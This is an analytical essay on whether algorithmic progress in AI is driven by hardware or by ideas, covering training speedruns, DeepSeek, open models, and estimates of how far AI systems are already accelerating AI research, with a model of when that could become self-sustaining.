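Many contestants had few resources. Three Yale students set the May 2026 record for a university course, after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a series of improvements in 2025, most of them by one person who had been studying language models in their spare time for only six months and called the ideas "pretty surface level".

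Muon is the contest's best evidence that a small group can find something important. Jordan and several collaborators developed it on a handful of chips. It changes how training adjusts a layer's weights. An ordinary adjustment tends to be large in a few directions and small in the rest, while Muon makes its size nearly equal in all directions. The exact calculation would have been too slow, so the group used a quick approximation. They had worked out many of the details in an even smaller contest, which used tiny photographs. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a leading model with a trillion parameters. This took a large cluster, and Moonshot first had to modify the method because training became unstable at that size.

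Most of the other gains are harder to interpret. Contestants took some methods from published research, including Google's work on its Gemma 2 models. In runs of about two minutes, they also used multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. The experiments behind that method used almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than those for any other invention in Barnett's catalogue. The contestants showed that a small run can benefit from it, but they already knew it was worth trying.

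The latest record is the hardest to interpret. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, which makes it about 400 times faster than the original baseline on the same hardware. While the GPUs train the network, ordinary processors that were mostly idle before build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

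The table helps most with passages that the network has probably never seen in training. On several such passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, a network without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases. Looking up the next word is a legitimate way to predict text, but it may not help much with the other things people want from a language model. Reaching a given loss 400 times faster therefore doesn't mean reaching a given level of ability 400 times faster.

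Jordan concedes that some of the contest's methods probably won't help larger models. In October 2024, when the record was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline, Jordan used the same methods to train a network twelve times as large. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that much of the gain survived at the larger size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, adds that the contest misses effects that depend on scale and that people partly tailor their entries to its target.

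### Repeating old results

Repeating an old result is much easier than producing it the first time. Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 for $73 in January 2026, about 1/600 of the original cost. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements came from Jordan's contest, so the contestants' work was useful beyond the contest.

Individuals can now go well beyond GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model written in the evenings, debugged on a gaming card and trained for 43 hours on eight rented chips. It scored 0.384 on CORE, a combined score from many tests, against GPT-2's 0.257. Training its 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The improvement came from seven years of progress in methods and data.

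How long would it take for a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to come within reach of someone like Vergnes? Suppose that person can afford 10²¹ FLOP, which cost roughly $700 to $2,000 to rent in 2026. Better methods would have to reduce the requirement 100,000-fold:

years needed = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²¹) ÷ log(yearly saving).

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a 100,000-fold reduction takes about 10.5 years (5 ÷ 0.477). If it falls sixfold each year, the same reduction takes about 6.4 years (5 ÷ 0.778). If a dollar also buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, the cost falls 100,000-fold in about 8.5 and 5.6 years, respectively.

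GPT-2's history suggests a longer wait. OpenAI trained it with about 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the run in Mintlify's guide reached the same CORE score with 4.3 × 10¹⁹. That is a 23- to 46-fold reduction in seven years, or only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction would take more than twenty years. The other 13- to 26-fold of the 600-fold fall in price came from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of the chips, which don't reduce the number of operations.

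Part of the difference could arise because some new methods help most in large training runs. Researchers base their estimates of threefold or greater yearly savings partly on such runs, and those methods lose some of their advantage as the budget shrinks towards 10²¹ FLOP. If the yearly saving is threefold at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls steadily, on a logarithmic scale, to 1.7-fold at 10²¹, the wait is nearly 15 years instead of 10.5.

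There may also be a limit to how far the requirement can fall. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann's formula recommends a model of roughly 2 billion parameters, which has limited room to store facts. But someone repeating an old result can train on a stronger model's answers, the method used for DistilBERT, or let the model look facts up. Both would shorten the wait, although the first requires someone to have already paid for the stronger model.

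### DeepSeek and the open models

People sometimes cite DeepSeek as proof that ingenuity can replace hardware. In 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024 and wrote its own software to hide the resulting delays. It also stored many numbers in eight bits and used a design in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters process each token.

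DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That was very little for a model close to the frontier, but DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The five DeepSeek studies in Barnett's catalogue together used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the compute for V3's final run. Eight H100s would need more than five years to run those studies.

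DeepSeek was therefore short of chips only by the standards of its largest competitors. High-Flyer, the investment firm that funded it, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips before the restrictions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

Barnett thinks a shortage of chips may push researchers towards methods that need less compute, and that export controls alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries. Several of DeepSeek's inventions fit the first idea, because they reduce memory use or communication between chips. But companies with plenty of chips also want to save money, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with more hardware.

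Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so people without large computers can use advanced AI without training it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

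These gaps are far shorter than the six to twenty years in the calculation above, because the companies behind the leading open models have large clusters. They show that methods spread quickly between well-equipped companies. Individuals still benefit, because they can study, modify and build on a capable model. For example, someone with a new idea for reinforcement learning can test it on a downloaded model without paying for pretraining.

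### Is a cheap idea still missing?

Some researchers think the most important idea is still undiscovered and would need little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, recalls a scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to discuss. A small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", and the system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes still takes much of this scenario seriously. The human brain shows that a learning method can work with far less data than language models need, and he thinks a machine using such a method might need surprisingly little compute.

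The compute may be affordable. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed is right, eight H100s could do twenty years of a brain's computation in about seven months, for about $125,000 in rental fees, and a baby's first year in eleven days. If Carlsmith's estimate, which is ten times higher, is right, the twenty years of computation would take the same machine about six years. A small team that knew the method could afford at least the seven-month run. But it might need thousands of attempts to find the method, and it could not always tell within the first eleven days which ones would succeed.

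Byrnes rejects the objection that somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed, because every important method was once undiscovered. Researchers in 2010 could have used the same argument to rule out the transformer. A better objection is that the brain may owe its efficiency to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If its initial wiring matters as much as its learning rule, a team would have many things to discover instead of one.

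In an August 2025 interview with Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes also said he expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous. He expects the danger to come from systems whose learning is more like the brain's. Shapira interviewed him again, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, after being surprised by a new coding agent. Since then, language models have settled famous open problems in mathematics, so any plateau must be much higher than many sceptics expected. Byrnes's own work doesn't test whether a method that needs little computing power exists, because he studies the brain to make future AI safe and has not tried to build such a method.

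John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million from investors to look for these ideas. He argued that general AI would take tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write, and perhaps half a dozen further insights. His evidence was that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only a small part of that is instructions for the brain.

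The DNA argument gives good reason to think the program could be short, but short programs can be very hard to find. dbrll's transformer fits in 32 kilobytes, including all its data, yet nobody wrote a transformer in the first forty years that computers could have run it. In 2025 Keen demonstrated a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and learns to play by moving the joystick. This is harder than playing a simulated game, because the game keeps running while the program computes its next move. It is still far from general AI, and DeepMind's program had learned simulated Atari games ten years earlier.

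The most authoritative person to argue that important ideas can be found on modest hardware is Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and a co-founder of OpenAI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought AI was returning to research because companies had plenty of compute but too few ideas about how to use it. He considered the central problem to be that models generalise much worse than people. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64.

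But Sutskever described the new age as research "just with big computers", so he wasn't arguing for research on modest hardware. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion. He argued that this bought nearly as much compute for research as larger rivals had, because they used much of theirs to serve customers and develop products. The company had released no product at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether its ideas were better.

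Anthropic disclosed that better methods had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports part of Sutskever's argument. But progress had not stalled for lack of ideas, and those methods came from a company with a very large research budget. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and neither Carmack nor Sutskever had publicly shown a comparable system.

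## Can computing power now produce the ideas itself?

For most of AI's history, faster computers could help produce new ideas only by running researchers' experiments. Now that AI systems do research, a company can also use computing power to come up with new methods. If this works well enough, the most ambitious claim about hardware, that its growth produces the insights, becomes almost literally true.

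### Labour and experiments

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour means choosing what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results, which either people or AI can do.

Ten times the labour with the same compute speeds up progress by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Ten times the compute with the same labour speeds it up by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8, and ten times both speeds it up tenfold.

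AI systems that do research run on chips, so hardware can now supply both the research labor and the compute for experiments. When people do all the research, a company that doubles its chips doubles only its compute for experiments. If AI did all the research, doubling the chips could double both inputs and therefore the rate of progress. This assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. Sandberg's point about serial bottlenecks also applies here, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

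Besides assuming the exponents, Greenblatt's formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, at least partly. Economists use a more general version to relax this:

progress = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r).

The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. As r approaches 0, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour grows and compute stays the same.

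| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No gain | No gain |
| Poorly (r = −1) | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| As in Greenblatt's formula (r = 0) | 3.5-fold | 45-fold |
| Easily (r = 0.5) | 4.8-fold | 318-fold |

In every row, increasing both inputs tenfold makes progress ten times as fast. But if labour is a poor replacement for experiments, increasing labour alone a thousandfold barely doubles the speed, because the researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

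In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on wages, staff and compute at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test which row is right. Labour and compute replaced each other easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The second version makes sense if a method has to be tested on a model of nearly full size. When training a model takes ten times as much compute, the same chips can run only a tenth as many such tests. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

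### How much research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the figure depends on what those models counted as leading. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research went, since Claude may have led the easier projects.

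Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

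Writing code is only part of research, and choosing what to do next may matter more. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributes judgement to research as well as code. But the comparison covered only single steps, and a research programme also requires someone to decide which question is worth months of work.

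In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic's staff also estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps the company as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought a gain that large very unlikely.

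Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled pilot study, which avoids relying on people's impressions. The study randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the study compares two AI models, it doesn't measure the total benefit of using AI. It also used a task with a clear score, and AI may help less with research whose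 results are harder to judge.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers to the work for eleven weeks. They saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

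The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

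The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that without unreleased models, the data would fit a single sudden jump, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace.

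METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Kaplan's later statement that most Claude models of 2026 had used little compute agrees with this.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, which is the part most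 relevant to whether AI labour can replace experiments.

#### How much faster must the researchers be?

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast underestimated algorithmic progress, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster methods would have to improve to produce the doubling. If methods normally supply half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth. If they normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

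Labour then has to increase by even more, because experiments don't speed up with it. Cotra assumed that labour and compute matter equally, so labour has to grow by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times for a two- to threefold acceleration in methods. Under Greenblatt's formula, a threefold acceleration takes about 7.4 times the labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which fits that estimate well, but their earlier estimate of fourfold already seemed too high to Greenblatt.

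#### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli objects that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the main cause, but research compute remains a possible one. If AI makes labour ten times as productive, experiments become more valuable. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that can buy chips at a constant price should then also use ten times the research compute.

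The formula then gives AI labour 55% of the combined gain and compute 45%, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to the additional experiments. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half, and says this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

It does depend on how much compute Anthropic actually moved into research. Chips were scarce, and Anthropic also needed them to serve customers. Suppose labour became ten times as productive while research compute only doubled. AI labour's share of the combined gain would then be

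0.55 × log 10 ÷ (0.55 × log 10 + 0.45 × log 2) ≈ 80%.

Figures for Anthropic's research compute in 2025 and 2026 would largely settle the question. Without them, Tadepalli's argument shows only what a company should have done, and METR's estimate depends partly on evidence that others can't see.

Limits on research compute would slow progress more if experiments contributed a large part of the acceleration, so the size of their contribution matters for regulation. It matters less for whether hardware produces better methods, because AI labour and experiments both use chips, and labour's use is no longer minor. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been 1% or less at the start. In 2024, by one estimate they cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research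 and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

### Discoveries with a known cost

One AI discovery with a published cost comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

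Renting an H100 costs roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so $100,000 would pay for 550 to 830 of them for 60 hours. Compute on that scale replaced a great deal of expert attention. But the $100,000 excludes the cost of training Mythos Preview, and the total number of hours doesn't show which steps the researcher suggested. One success also doesn't establish the average cost of a discovery. If nine similar attempts on other schemes had failed, that average would be about $1 million.

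The human part is easier to see in the 2026 records for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution to this equation is x = 3, y = 5, and a standard procedure produces infinitely many others from it. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, so this curve has rank one. Curves of high rank are extremely rare.

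The record rank of an elliptic curve rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. People using AI-assisted searches then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The main idea came from the mathematician Noam Elkies, who pioneered the technique in 2006, but with AI and computing power the searchers made much more progress with it than people had before. It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more examples won't answer that.

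The HAWK attack is better evidence than the curves that AI can find something experts have missed. The curves show how much a large search can achieve with an existing idea. People can check the answers to both problems, so an AI can make many bad attempts without misleading anyone for long. Only some AI research is this easy to check. Researchers can confirm in minutes that a change makes a program run faster, but confirming that a new design helps large models may take an expensive training run.

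### Buying ideas with hardware

These results support the view that computing power can now produce insights. A company with a capable model and a suitable problem can sometimes get an idea its employees did not have by spending money on chips. It can also run many more attempts than it could hire people to make. Moravec argued that discovery depends on having enough attempts, which he compared to lottery tickets. His argument relied on people to make those attempts, but AI systems can now make some of them.

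One could also credit the same results to earlier ideas. In 2010, nobody could have obtained an attack on a signature scheme by renting more processors, no matter how much they spent. People first had to invent the transformer, learn how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on, and train models to reason at length. The models also learned from centuries of written mathematics and science. Someone who thinks progress is limited by ideas can therefore accept everything Anthropic has measured and attribute it to those earlier ideas.

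These two views are compatible as accounts of the past, especially since many of the earlier ideas needed experiments on fast machines, but they differ about the future. If AI can find the next method as important as the transformer, people had to supply only the early insights, and hardware can supply the later ones. If AI mostly improves and combines methods that people have already found, more hardware will speed up progress until those methods can't be improved much further.

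The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these possibilities. AI has now produced many mathematical results that go beyond routine search, so it can do more than apply known techniques. But no public evidence shows an AI system independently inventing a new way of training AI as important as the transformer. Anthropic keeps its most valuable methods secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none exists.

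### Would progress continue on fixed hardware?

If AI alone could drive its own improvement, progress could speed up without more chips or people. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe the disagreement about this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Some researchers expect AI systems to find methods for building better AI systems, which then find better methods in turn, until several years of progress happen in one. Others expect progress to slow because improvements become harder to find or because experiments need more chips.

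Cunningham and colleagues worked out where the boundary lies. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if its rate keeps increasing while human labour and all kinds of compute stay fixed. In their main model, this happens when

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of methods on AI > 1.

The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast the inputs to research grow. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that both had been growing threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. To measure how methods affect AI, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. Each extra point then has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

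If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, AI gains about seven points on the index. For the next threefold improvement to come just as quickly with the same chips and staff, the better AI has to make research about three times as productive. If the gain in productivity is smaller, progress continues, but each threefold improvement takes longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% a point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 over 16 points. That is how much higher Claude Opus 4.8 scored than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. They considered fourfold very likely too high, and it describes only the human part of research. If labour has the weight it has in Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour makes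 research as a whole only 2.1 times as productive, or about 5% a point.

On this calculation, hardware still had to grow for progress to keep accelerating. But the threshold depends heavily on how fast methods have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues used a 2024 estimate of that rate. The table shows the results for two of the later estimates, assuming research inputs still grew threefold a year.

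| Yearly saving in compute from better methods | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as in the paper | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold, from combined benchmarks | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

With a tenfold saving, the estimated 9% would already be above the threshold, but the more cautious 5% would not. If research inputs grew more than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on AI coders suggests they recently did, the threshold rises again.

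The effect of AI on research is also increasing. If the staff's estimates of fourfold and then twelvefold are right, AI labour tripled in value within months. This increase would exceed the 15% threshold, with labour weighted as in Greenblatt's formula, if the models gained fewer than about four index points over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

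Such an acceleration could still be short-lived. Some improvements have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite only doubles its speed. AI may also improve just one part of the work. If training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half and can't fall much further until somebody improves the other process.

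Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that people want. AI could become much better at optimising programs without becoming equally good at tasks where success is hard to measure. Their calculation assumes that better methods help at every scale of training. Epoch AI observes that methods that help only in larger training runs would make compute a bottleneck for automated researchers, though they might find ways around it.

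An AI company could test much of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and replacing some of the people with AI workers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such an experiment, so the weight of each input in Greenblatt's formula is still a guess.
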